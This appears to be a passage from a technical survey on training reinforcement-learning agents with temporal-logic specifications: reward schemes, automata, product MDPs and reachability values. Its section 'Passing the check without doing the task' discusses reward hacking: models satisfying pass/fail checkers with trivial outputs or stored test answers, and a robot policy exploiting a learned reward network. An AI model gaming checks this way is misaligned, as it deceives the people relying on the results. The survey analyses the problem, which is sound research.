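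Each task in the dataset includes one trajectory that should satisfy the formula and one that should violate it. On the search-and-rescue tasks, the best system's formulas classified the first trajectory correctly 75% of the time and the second 79% of the time, but they classified both correctly only 54% of the time. The share of correct formulas was also 54%. Testing on a pair of well-chosen trajectories therefore exposed most of the mistakes, while testing on either one alone would have greatly overstated the system's accuracy.

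A formula can be valid LTL and still mean something other than the original sentence. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that non-experts have trouble spotting this, and asks language models to explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula expresses. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, add two automatic checks to a translator. One tests whether any trajectory can satisfy the formula, and the other whether any can violate it. These checks would catch the formula F stairs and G (not stairs), which no trajectory satisfies, and the formula F desk or G (not desk), which every trajectory satisfies. But they would accept the formula F mailroom and F desk, which can be satisfied or violated but doesn't require the right order.

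Such checks can miss many errors. In tests on requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices, 86% of the translator's formulas passed both checks, but only 28% were logically equivalent to the reference formula. Some of the other formulas may be reasonable readings of ambiguous requirements, so 28% could understate the translator's accuracy.

### The detector behind each proposition

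Even a correct formula is unreliable if the labelling function mislabels states. In a simulator, a programmer can usually write this function from the exact positions of objects, but a real robot has to infer the labels from cameras and other sensors. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) note in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep reinforcement learning with formal languages relies on hand-written labelling functions based on the simulator.

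Olivieri and colleagues criticise the practice of treating this function as a black box. A reader who sees "at the object" in a formula cannot tell how close the robot must be, and a programmer may have to write new detectors for every task. They propose putting the condition itself into the formula. For a robot at position $(x, y)$ that has to collect an object at $(x_o, y_o)$, part of the condition would be

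$$(x - x_o)^2 + (y - y_o)^2 < r^2,$$

which means that the robot is within a distance $r$ of the object. Other parts can specify the object's ID and its maximum weight, and general-purpose software evaluates the whole condition. This makes the definition visible and easier to reuse, but the robot still needs accurate values for its position and the object's weight.

Small labelling errors can have a large effect. As an invented example, suppose the stairwell detector gives a false alarm on 0.1% of steps, independently of the other steps. A robot that never goes near the stairs will get through 500 steps without a false alarm with probability

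$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61,$$

so a perfectly safe policy appears to satisfy G (not stairs) only 61% of the time. Now suppose the desk detector has the same false-alarm rate. A robot that never reaches the desk then has a 63% chance of appearing to satisfy F desk within 1,000 steps. One wrong label usually changes a sum of rewards by only a small amount, but it can reverse the verdict of a formula.

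Errors tied to particular places are worse, because the agent can learn to exploit them. If the desk detector also responds to a similar table beside the mailroom, a robot can satisfy the first clause without going to the desk. When going to the desk is risky, stopping at the table is more likely to satisfy the formula, so a better learning algorithm would find the wrong behaviour more reliably.

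Sometimes the robot does not know in advance which labels belong to which places. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) describes a drone that has to visit one region and then another, given only a probability for each possible location. The method assumes that labels are fixed, and the robot makes a new plan whenever it observes one. Some earlier planners instead treated labels as appearing and disappearing at random. Under that model, if a label has a 20% chance of appearing at a location on each step, waiting there for $n$ steps succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^n$, so a robot that waits long enough is almost certain to see it. But if the region is actually somewhere else, the robot waits forever. Taheri and Aksaray's method depends on sensors that are accurate at close range, so it can handle missing knowledge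 but not a detector that keeps making the same mistake.

Another option is to learn the detectors from examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to label states, using a fixed set of trajectories in which every state had the correct labels. Their agent then learned new tasks by reinforcement learning, working out its own rewards from the classifier's labels alone. The tasks were written as reward machines, which can express LTLf goals. The researchers tested the agent in a grid world seen as images and with a simulated robot arm, drawers and coloured boxes.

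In the grid world, the agent almost always completed tasks such as visiting a red, then a blue, then a green object while avoiding triangles. With the robot arm, it learned to pick up three boxes in order, even though no example trajectory involved more than one box. The agent could combine what it had learned about each proposition, so the examples did not have to include the whole task. However, a hand-written function labelled the examples perfectly, so these results do not show how well the method copes with careless human labelling. Li and colleagues warn that the propositions themselves can be ambiguous, since "lifted" could mean a centimetre off the table or held securely in the air.

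### Passing the check without doing the task

A formula and its labels are therefore still proxies for the designer's goal. Satisfaction probability measures how likely the detected labels are to satisfy the written formula, but the designer cares about what happens to the parcel.

Training a language model on a pass/fail checker raises the same problem. Suppose that the model writes a program and receives 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. Its expected return is already the probability of passing, so replacing the reward with a satisfaction probability would change nothing. That probability has two parts:

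$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{pass and task done}) + P(\text{pass and task not done}).$$

Training can increase either part. A program that stores the expected answers to the tests, for example, adds to the second.

Quansah and Bonnah trained their translator partly on a reward of this kind. The model earned reward if its output could be parsed as a formula and if the formula passed the two checks, and it lost some reward if the output needed repairs. This reward doesn't depend on what the requirement means, so a model that answered every requirement with F p, for some proposition p, would earn the full amount.

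Quansah and Bonnah do not report that their model did this. It had first learned from more than 200,000 pairs of requirements and translations. The checker also seems to have helped, since removing it from training reduced the share of equivalent formulas by over 30% in relative terms. Still, 86% of formulas passed the checks and only 28% were equivalent to the reference, so at least 58% passed without being equivalent. F p would succeed much less often if each formula were tested on one trajectory that should pass and one that should fail, as English and colleagues did.

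Li and colleagues found a clearer case of an agent scoring high without doing the task, though theirs was a simulated robot, not a language model. As a baseline for their own method, they trained a network to predict the rewards for whole tasks directly, without using the formula's structure. On the robot-arm tasks, the resulting policy earned a high return according to this network but almost nothing according to the true labels, so anyone looking only at the network's scores would have wrongly concluded that the robot had learned to lift the boxes.

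## Training with an automaton and a surrogate reward

A temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a whole trajectory, but standard learning algorithms need a reward after every action. A designer who has a formula and a reliable labelling function therefore still needs to construct a reward. Usually, software translates the formula into an automaton, and the designer combines the automaton with the environment to form a product MDP, attaches rewards to the automaton's accepting states, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the result. Most of the difficulty is in attaching the rewards, because several schemes that look reasonable favour the wrong policy.

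### From formula to automaton

An automaton has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads the labels of a trajectory, one label per step. The docking robot's formula, (not pit) U dock, needs three states, and the automaton starts in "travelling":

| State | Label read | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| travelling | neither dock nor pit | travelling |
| travelling | dock | docked |
| travelling | pit | failed |
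| docked | anything | docked |
| failed | anything | failed |

The robot has satisfied the formula as soon as the automaton reaches its accepting state, "docked". Tasks that never end need a more general rule. A Büchi automaton accepts a trajectory if its run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The docking automaton also follows this rule, because it stays in "docked" forever once it gets there.

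The patrol task "visit A and B forever" is written GF a and GF b. Its automaton needs two states and starts in "A next":

| State | Label read | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A next | no a | A next |
| A next | a | B next |
| B next | no b | B next |
| B next | b | A next (accepting) |

This automaton marks a transition as accepting instead of a state, and both conventions are common. Each accepting transition completes a round, so the automaton accepts exactly when the robot completes infinitely many rounds. If the robot stays at A forever, it never completes a round and the automaton rejects.

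Both automata are deterministic, which means that from any state, each label leads to exactly one next state. Some formulas, including the pendulum formula F G up, have no deterministic Büchi automaton. If F G up had one, the automaton would have to reach an accepting state eventually whenever the pendulum stayed up, because a pendulum that stays up from now on satisfies the formula. If the pendulum fell after that and was raised again, the automaton would have to reach an accepting state again, for the same reason. Repeating this forever gives a trajectory that the automaton accepts even though the pendulum falls infinitely often, which violates the formula.

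Rabin automata avoid this problem with a richer acceptance condition. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets $(B_i, G_i)$, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits $G_i$ infinitely often and $B_i$ only finitely often. For F G up, one pair is enough, with the "down" transitions in $B$ and the "up" transitions in $G$. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton, although its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

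A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) keeps the simpler acceptance rule and allows a limited kind of choice. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, draw one for a formula of the form F G up. It stays in state 0 until the agent chooses to jump to state 1, in effect predicting that the pendulum will stay up from then on. State 1 is accepting, but a single fall sends the automaton to state 2 permanently. Every move after the jump is deterministic. The agent treats the jump as an extra action that changes the automaton's state without moving the pendulum. If it jumps too early, it fails that episode but can try jumping later in the next one.

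Büchi automata with unrestricted choices do not suit MDPs, because the right choice may depend on labels that the agent has not seen yet. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a robot will spend the rest of its time at A or at B, and the formula is (F G a) or (F G b). Every trajectory satisfies the formula, but an automaton that requires a choice between F G a and F G b before the toss accepts only half of them. An LDBA can let the agent wait until after the toss. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) calls an automaton "good for MDPs" if making its choices on the fly never lowers the highest achievable satisfaction probability in any MDP. Suitably constructed LDBAs have this property.

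LDBAs can also be smaller than Rabin automata. In *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) give a robot the task of visiting one target at least once and alternating forever between another target and a user, without hitting obstacles. The formula for this task needs 11 states as a Rabin automaton and 5 as an LDBA.

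### The product MDP

Each state of the product MDP pairs an environment state with an automaton state. When the robot moves, the environment determines its new position, the labelling function gives that position's label, and the automaton reads the label. The docking robot has 22 positions and its automaton has 3 states, which gives 66 pairs, but the robot can reach only 22 of them. For example, it can never be in the pit while the automaton is in "docked".

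The docking robot doesn't need an automaton to choose its actions, but the car that must visit the petrol station exactly once does. Its automaton has the states "no visit yet", "one visit" and "too many visits", so a policy that looks only at the product state can leave home before the first visit and stay at home afterwards. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) rely on the more general fact that, with a suitable LDBA, some policy that looks only at the current product state achieves the highest possible satisfaction probability. Standard algorithms search for this kind of policy.

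Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, trained an agent on the patrol formula in a grid of 25 cells, with a third region to avoid. In some cells, the trained policy's action depends on the automaton's state, since the agent may be on its way to A or to B. They also controlled the traffic lights at two intersections, where the environment had 320 states and the automaton 37, so the product had 11,840.

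The designer does not have to build the whole product in advance. Hasanbeig and colleagues run the automaton alongside the environment and update its state as labels arrive. Because the automaton is fully known, the agent only has to learn how the environment behaves. What a robot learns from slipping on the way from A to B also applies on the way back. Sadigh and colleagues used this overlap to share each observation among all product states with the same position, and Voloshin and colleagues used it to generate extra training data from each real trajectory.

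### Where a run ends

In the product MDP, whether a robot satisfies a formula forever depends on which end component it reaches. An end component is a set of states, with some of the actions available in each, where these actions never take the robot out of the set and allow it to get from any state in the set to any other. A robot that enters an end component can therefore stay there forever and visit every state in it infinitely often.

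Under any policy, a run almost surely ends in an end component. The product has finitely many states and actions, so the run must repeat some of them infinitely often. If an action has some chance, say 1%, of leading to a state, an agent that takes the action infinitely often will almost surely land in that state infinitely often. So the repeated actions never lead outside the repeated states. The run also keeps returning to each of these states, so the agent can get from any of them to any other.

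If the automaton accepts the run, the repeated part contains an accepting state or transition and is called an accepting end component. An agent that reaches one can keep returning to that state or transition forever, so the highest probability of satisfying the goal is the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. For the docking robot, the loop at the dock is accepting and the loop in the pit is not. For a patrol, an accepting end component might be a circuit through A and B.

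A designer who knows all the transition probabilities can find the accepting end components with graph algorithms and then calculate the policy most likely to reach them. A learning agent usually doesn't even know which transitions are possible, so it needs a surrogate reward that it can collect as it acts and that, when maximised, leads it to the same policy.

For tasks with a fixed last step, the designer can simply give a reward of 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state at the end, without discounting. The expected return then equals the satisfaction probability. The schemes below are for formulas on infinite trajectories.

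### Paying for every acceptance

An obvious reward is 1 for each visit to an accepting state, with ordinary discounting. This favours frequent acceptance, which the formula doesn't require. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, action A leads with certainty to a loop that accepts every second step. Action B leads with probability $\alpha$ to a loop that accepts on every step, and otherwise to permanent failure. The expected returns are

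$$\text{A: } \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

B has the higher return whenever $\alpha(1+\gamma) > 1$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, A returns about 50 and B returns 60, so the agent chooses B and has a 40% chance of failure, although A would have succeeded with certainty. Voloshin and colleagues say the mistake occurs at every discount factor, but their formula gives this narrower condition. In the earlier example, a discount factor closer to 1 led the docking robot to take the safe corridor. Here it makes the mistake more likely, because it gives more weight to how often the automaton accepts in the long run.

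Sadigh and colleagues based their reward on Rabin acceptance. For each pair $(B_i, G_i)$, they defined a reward that is positive in $G_i$ and negative in $B_i$, and trained a separate policy on it. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then training on at least one of these rewards will find such a policy, given a discount factor close enough to 1 and a large enough penalty.

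Hahn and colleagues refuted this claim in 2018 with two counterexamples. In one, a robot starts in a corner of a two-by-two grid and must settle in either adjacent cell without ever entering the opposite corner. It can rest or "go", which moves it to its horizontal or vertical neighbour at random. A robot that goes once and then rests always succeeds.

But the automaton has two Rabin pairs, one for each good cell, and each reward treats only one of those cells as a success. If the robot lands in the other cell, the policy that maximises the reward moves on. Suppose that "go" picks each direction with probability 1/2. The robot reaches the rewarded cell at once with probability 1/2, and otherwise its next move takes it back to the start or into the forbidden cell with equal probability. Its chance $V$ of ever settling in the rewarded cell then satisfies

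$$V = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,V,$$

so $V = 2/3$. Both trained policies fail a third of the time on a task that the robot could always complete. A Büchi automaton avoids this because it has a single accepting condition, and its agent can decide which cell to settle in after it has landed. The other counterexample has just one Rabin pair and nothing to penalise, and there the reward fails because it favours frequent acceptance.

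Hasanbeig and colleagues use an LDBA that can have several accepting sets, all of which the run must visit infinitely often. For the patrol, these could be the visits to A and the visits to B. They reward the agent for visiting one set, then give no reward for returning to it until the agent has visited the others. A robot that stays at A therefore gets only one reward. They state a theorem that maximising the expected return also maximises the satisfaction probability.

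This theorem has the same weakness, since two policies can both visit every set forever at different speeds. Hahn and colleagues had raised the problem against an earlier version of the method, and Hasanbeig and colleagues replied to them in an appendix. In the disputed example, going right pays on every step but works only with probability $1-\nu$, while going left always works and pays on every third step. With a discount factor below 1, left has the higher return only if

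$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2} > 1 - \nu.$$

The left-hand side is always below 1/3, so if going right fails 10% of the time, no discount factor below 1 makes the agent go left. Hasanbeig and colleagues reply that their algorithm learns in episodes, which allows a discount factor of exactly 1. However, their calculation for this case counts the same number of rewards for both actions, although going left takes three times as many steps to collect them. Their algorithm limits the number of steps in an episode. In 300 steps, going right earns 270 rewards on average and going left earns 100, so the agent still goes right.

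The same paper describes an experiment in which the reward is useful for a different reason. A robot with noisy controls had to keep visiting two places forever, and it risked hitting an obstacle on every journey. It was almost certain to hit one eventually, so every policy had a satisfaction probability of 0 and the formula could not rank them. The reward still distinguished between policies because the robot received it for visits made before the collision.

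### Ending the run at random

In 2018 Hahn and colleagues proposed a reward that does not depend on how often the automaton accepts. Each time the product MDP makes an accepting transition, the run ends in success with probability $1-\zeta$ and continues with probability $\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is just below 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the run ends this way and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A run that would accept infinitely often almost surely ends in success, however many steps separate the acceptances.

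The scheme makes an error when a run accepts a few times and then fails. If it would make $n$ accepting transitions in total, it still ends in success with probability

$$1 - \zeta^n.$$

If a robot completes 100 patrol rounds and then falls down the stairs, its run violates the formula, so its true score is 0. The scheme instead gives it about 0.63 at $\zeta = 0.99$ and about 0.01 at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

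Hahn and colleagues prove that the error disappears as $\zeta$ approaches 1. Let $a$ be a policy's satisfaction probability in the product, $p(\zeta)$ its probability of ending in success under the scheme, and $f$ the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in its final component. Then

$$a \le p(\zeta) \le a + (1-\zeta) f.$$

The scheme never underrates a policy, and it overrates one by at most $(1-\zeta)f$. If this error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best for every policy, the scheme selects the best policy. For example, if $f$ is at most 100 and the gap is 0.1, any $\zeta$ above 0.999 is enough. In an unknown environment, however, the designer knows neither the bound on $f$ nor the gap, so no fixed value of $\zeta$ is guaranteed to work in every environment.

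In theory, any value of $\zeta$ works when some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, because only such a policy can score exactly 1. In practice, a score of 0.999999 is hard to tell from 1. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a model with two chains of states. One chain accepted at every step but ended in failure, and the other accepted only once it reached the end, and then forever. At $\zeta = 0.5$, a failing run with 20 acceptances scores 0.999999.

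They trained Q-learning for 20,000 episodes at each of several values of $\zeta$. When $\zeta$ was low, the learned values of the two chains were equal, so the policy chose between them at random and had a satisfaction probability of 0.5. Once $\zeta$ was high enough for the learned values to differ, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. A designer who saw a steady 0.5 would therefore have had little warning that a slightly larger $\zeta$ would solve the task.

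A high $\zeta$ also delays the reward. With $\zeta = 0.9999$, a successful run makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it ends. If these transitions occur every 10 steps, the robot needs about 100,000 steps to receive its first reward.

### Discounting only at acceptances

The 2020 paper by Hahn and colleagues removes most of this delay. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, so the first reward arrives at the first acceptance. The run still stops there with probability $1-\zeta$. This scheme multiplies every policy's expected reward by the same factor, $1/(1-\zeta)$, so the ranking of policies does not change. The probability that the run has not stopped before the $i$th acceptance is $\zeta^{i-1}$, so the designer can instead let the run continue and give a reward of $\zeta^{i-1}$ for that acceptance, which discounts rewards per acceptance rather than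 per time step.

Voloshin and colleagues use the same rule under the name eventual discounting, with accepting states in place of transitions. They add an explicit bound on how much satisfaction probability the agent can lose by maximising this reward:

$$\text{loss} \le 2\,\log(1/\gamma)\,\sup_\pi O_\pi,$$

where $\gamma$ plays the part of $\zeta$ and $O_\pi$ is the expected number of acceptances on the trajectories of policy $\pi$ that fail. If no policy averages more than 100 such acceptances, the loss is at most 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.9999$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about 2, which is no information about a probability.

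The bound can also be useless at every discount factor. Suppose a robot is in an accepting loop, leaving the loop means certain failure, and a randomised policy leaves with probability $\varepsilon$ on each round. That policy fails with probability 1, after about $1/\varepsilon$ acceptances on average, so $O_\pi$ grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Hahn and colleagues avoid this in their proof by comparing only the finitely many deterministic policies on the product states.

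Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use two discount factors. An accepting state pays $1-\gamma_B$ and discounts what follows by $\gamma_B$. All other states pay nothing and discount by $\gamma$, which is much closer to 1. They prove that the value of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability as both factors approach 1, provided that

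$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} \to 0.$$

This condition makes the discount for waiting negligible compared with the discount for accepting. They also prove that, beyond some threshold that again depends on the environment, the policy with the highest return has the highest satisfaction probability.

For a run that accepts every 10 steps, nine ordinary steps separate one acceptance from the next. Its value $v$, measured from an accepting state, is the reward there plus the discounted value of starting again:

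$$v = (1-\gamma_B) + \gamma_B\,\gamma^9\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^9}.$$

With $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9999$, this is about 0.918, although the run satisfies the formula and should score 1. With $\gamma = 0.99999$, it is 0.991. If the agent could instead try to reach a loop that accepts on every step, but would succeed only with probability 0.95, that option would be worth 0.95 at both settings. The agent would therefore take the risk when $\gamma = 0.9999$ and avoid it when $\gamma = 0.99999$.

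The table compares the schemes on three runs, each starting at an acceptance. The values are scaled so that a run that accepts at every step forever scores 1.

| Scheme and parameters | Accepts every step forever | Accepts every 10 steps forever | Accepts 100 times in a row, then never |
|---|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary discounting, 0.99 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.634 |
| Ordinary discounting, 0.9999 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
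| Hahn and colleagues, or eventual discounting, 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.634 |
| Hahn and colleagues, or eventual discounting, 0.9999 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Bozkurt and colleagues, 0.99 and 0.9999 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.634 |
| Bozkurt and colleagues, 0.99 and 0.99999 | 1 | 0.991 | 0.634 |
| Bozkurt and colleagues, 0.9999 and 0.99999 | 1 | 0.526 | 0.010 |

A designer using two discount factors has to balance two errors. Raising $\gamma_B$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 almost removes the failing run's undeserved score, but if $\gamma$ stays at 0.99999, the score of the slow but successful run falls from 0.991 to 0.526. $\gamma$ has to rise to 0.9999999 to bring that score back to 0.991.

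Bozkurt and colleagues tested the settings 0.99 and 0.99999 on a grid of 20 cells, where a robot had to settle in a safe cell without entering an unsafe one. The robot sometimes slipped sideways, and from one corner the shortest route to safety carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, it had learned to take a longer route that almost surely avoided the unsafe cells. In two cells where the highest possible probability of satisfying the goal was 0.8, its estimates were 0.79 and 0.81.

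### Wrong solutions to the Bellman equation

The schemes without a second discount factor look better in the table because they give slow and fast runs the same score, but the second discount factor is there to help the learning algorithm find the correct values. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 in the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues removes the error for slow runs and, apart from scaling, gives the 2020 scheme of Hahn and colleagues.

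The pit loops to itself and pays nothing, so without discounting its Bellman equation is

$$V(\text{pit}) = V(\text{pit}).$$

Every number satisfies this. The correct value is 0, but if the algorithm starts with an estimate of 1, experience in the pit will never lower it. The short route then appears to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, the same as the safe corridor, so the robot has no reason to avoid the pit. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that if every estimate starts at 1, Q-learning can never lower any of them.

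Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, studied this problem for the scheme with two discount factors, because many earlier papers had allowed one of them to be 1. Once the policy is fixed, every run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and in which it keeps revisiting every state. Such a group is called rejecting if it contains no accepting state, and the pit is the simplest example. They show that the Bellman equation can have several solutions when a discount factor is 1, and that requiring the values in all rejecting groups to be 0 leaves only the correct one. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) applies this condition to dynamic programming, which computes values by repeated Bellman updates in a known model.

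A learning agent cannot always identify the rejecting groups. The docking automaton moves to "failed" when the robot enters the pit, so the designer can end the episode there and set the value to 0. But if a patrolling robot enters a room whose door locks behind it, leaving no way to reach B, the automaton stays in "B next" even though the task has become impossible. Detecting this requires knowledge of the environment's transitions, which the robot doesn't have in advance.

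Starting every estimate at 0 helps, but Q-learning can still go wrong if the agent can wait. Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state. Suppose the docking robot has only the short route, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and can also wait at the start. After some lucky attempts, its estimate for moving might reach 0.97. Without discounting, waiting is worth as much as the best action afterwards, so the estimate for waiting rises towards 0.97 too. Later failures bring the estimate for moving back to 0.9, but the estimate for waiting cannot fall, because each update moves it towards the highest estimate at the start, which is never lower than the estimate for waiting itself. The robot then prefers to wait and does so forever, so its probability of satisfying the goal is 0, even though its estimate for waiting may be as high as 0.97.

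A discount factor just below 1 eventually corrects this, but can take a long time. With $\gamma = 0.99999$, the estimate for waiting needs about 7,500 updates to fall from 0.97 to 0.9, even if each update replaces the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs about 75,000.

Even if every estimate is correct, the docking robot may never dock. If it can either wait or take the safe corridor, both actions have a value of 1 without discounting, and a robot that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting stays where it is. Hahn and colleagues noticed such ties in their 2018 experiments, so their software chooses at random among the actions with the highest value. The robot then eventually takes the corridor.

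In all these cases, the agent's estimated value is higher than its true satisfaction probability, so the designer should compare the estimate with the share of test runs that succeed. An estimate of 0.97 for a robot that never docks points to a false solution or a bad tie. Retraining with $\zeta$ or $\gamma_B$ closer to 1 also helps. If the policy changes and succeeds more often, the old setting was probably rewarding acceptances on runs that later fail.

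For small models with known probabilities, a model checker can calculate the true satisfaction probability. *Mungojerrie*, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, describes a tool that combines such a checker with implementations of several reward schemes. In the 2018 experiments, an early version of the tool confirmed the learned probabilities on all 21 test models, the largest of which had 122 environment states and a 9-state automaton. These results support the theory, but they provide little evidence about training with neural networks, where initial estimates are rarely exactly 0 and an update in one state can change the values of others.

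### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite machine that reads labels like an automaton but outputs a reward on each transition instead of accepting or rejecting the whole run. The docking automaton becomes a reward machine if the transition into "docked" gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. The patrol automaton becomes one if each completed round gives a reward of 1. In both cases, the agent learns in the same kind of product, which records the machine's state alongside the robot's position.

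A designer can also write a reward machine without starting from a formula. It could give a reward of 1 for each delivered parcel and an extra 5 for every tenth one, which no true-or-false formula can express. But a reward machine has no acceptance condition, so the optimal behaviour depends on how the learning algorithm adds up the rewards. With ordinary discounting, the patrol machine gives faster rounds a higher total reward, which can make a risky shortcut worthwhile. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* constructs reward machines for which the policy with the highest long-run average reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) report in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that their average-reward method outperformed discounting on tasks that continue without resets.

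## Training with reachability value functions

A surrogate reward lets a standard algorithm learn from a formula, but the algorithm still adds up rewards, so a risky policy can score higher than a safe one by collecting them faster. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory about reaching targets and avoiding obstacles, instead scores a trajectory by its best or worst moment. When the worst moment sets the score, good steps cannot make up for a single failure. Researchers have adapted reachability value functions to reinforcement learning, and for the basic tasks these values are the best achievable robustness scores of temporal-logic formulas.

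### Maxima and minima instead of sums

Suppose that every state $x$ of the docking robot's environment has two numbers. The target margin $r(x)$ is positive at the dock and negative elsewhere. The safety margin $q(x)$ is the robot's distance from the pit, which becomes negative inside it. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, give the usual scores for three tasks. In discrete steps, these are

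$$\text{reach: } \max_t r(x_t) \qquad \text{avoid: } \min_t q(x_t) \qquad \text{reach-avoid: } \max_t \min\Bigl\{r(x_t),\ \min_{s \le t} q(x_s)\Bigr\}.$$

The reach score is the robustness score of F r, and the avoid score is that of G q. The reach-avoid score is that of q U (q and r), which requires q when the robot arrives as well as before. The simpler formula q U r requires q only before arrival. The docking robot succeeds on the same runs under either formula, because the dock is not in the pit. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) notes that temporal-logic notation is increasingly common in reachability research.

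To derive a Bellman equation, split a trajectory into its current state and the rest. The highest target margin occurs either now or later, and so does the lowest safety margin. An until formula can come true now, with score $r(x)$, or later, with a score equal to the smaller of $q(x)$ and the score of the rest. Suppose that the environment is deterministic, so that action $a$ always leads from $x$ to the same state $f(x,a)$. A better future never lowers a maximum or a minimum, so the robot should choose the action whose next state has the highest value:

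$$V_{\mathrm F}(x) = \max\bigl\{r(x),\ \max_a V_{\mathrm F}(f(x,a))\bigr\}$$

$$V_{\mathrm G}(x) = \min\bigl\{q(x),\ \max_a V_{\mathrm G}(f(x,a))\bigr\}$$

$$V_{\mathrm U}(x) = \max\bigl\{r(x),\ \min\{q(x),\ \max_a V_{\mathrm U}(f(x,a))\}\bigr\}$$

For example, suppose a corridor has three cells with safety margins of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, followed by a dock with a target margin of 0.8. The until equation, solved backwards from the dock, gives the dock a value of 0.8, the last cell min{0.5, 0.8} = 0.5, and the middle cell min{0.3, 0.5} = 0.3. The first cell also has a value of 0.3, despite its margin of 0.6, because a cell's value can't exceed the smallest safety margin on the way to the dock.

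The sign of the value shows whether the robot can complete the task from a given state, and the magnitude shows by what margin. If any trajectory satisfies the formula, the highest score is at least 0, so a policy that achieves this score also satisfies the formula.

### Margins in different units

A minimum compares two numbers, so the answer can depend on the units in which the designer measures them. Suppose the robot can choose between two routes, where the target score measures how well it lines up with the charger:

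| Route | Clearance from the pit | Target score | Value | Value with target scores multiplied by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

With the original scores, B wins because its weaker margin is 0.4 and A's is 0.2. If the designer multiplies both target scores by any positive factor below 0.5, such as 0.4, A wins instead, even though the routes are unchanged and both still satisfy the formula.

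The designer therefore still has to choose numbers, much as with a reward, but a poor choice does less harm in a deterministic environment. Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so it can change which successful route the robot prefers but cannot make the robot prefer a failing route to a successful one. A designer with no view on whether clearance or alignment matters more can use 1 for true and −1 for false. The two routes then tie, but the values no longer give any information about near misses.

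### Discounted equations

The undiscounted equations are hard to learn from because, like those for some surrogate rewards, they have false solutions. Suppose the robot parks forever in a place with a safety margin of 0.5. The equation for G q becomes

$$V = \min\{0.5,\ V\},$$

which every number up to 0.5 satisfies. The correct value is 0.5, but if the algorithm starts with an estimate of −1, it never corrects it. Reach tasks have the opposite problem, because an estimate that starts too high can stay too high.

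Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019, which Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, describe and build on. Without random disturbances, the discounted equation is

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,q(x) + \gamma \min\bigl\{q(x),\ \max_a V(f(x,a))\bigr\}.$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ it ends immediately, and the robot keeps its current margin as its score. For the parked robot, the only solution is now 0.5. More generally, each round of updates multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at most $\gamma$. The update is therefore a contraction, so repeating it leads to the same solution from any starting point.

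The disadvantage is that the value can have the wrong sign. Suppose a robot is sliding on ice towards the pit and cannot stop. Its margin is 1 until it falls in after $k$ steps, and −1 from then on. The true value is −1, but the discounted equation gives $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is positive when the robot is seven or more steps away, so the robot appears safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it appears safe when it is 69 or more steps away. For avoid tasks, the error always makes the value too high, because the current margin is never lower than the worst margin from now on.

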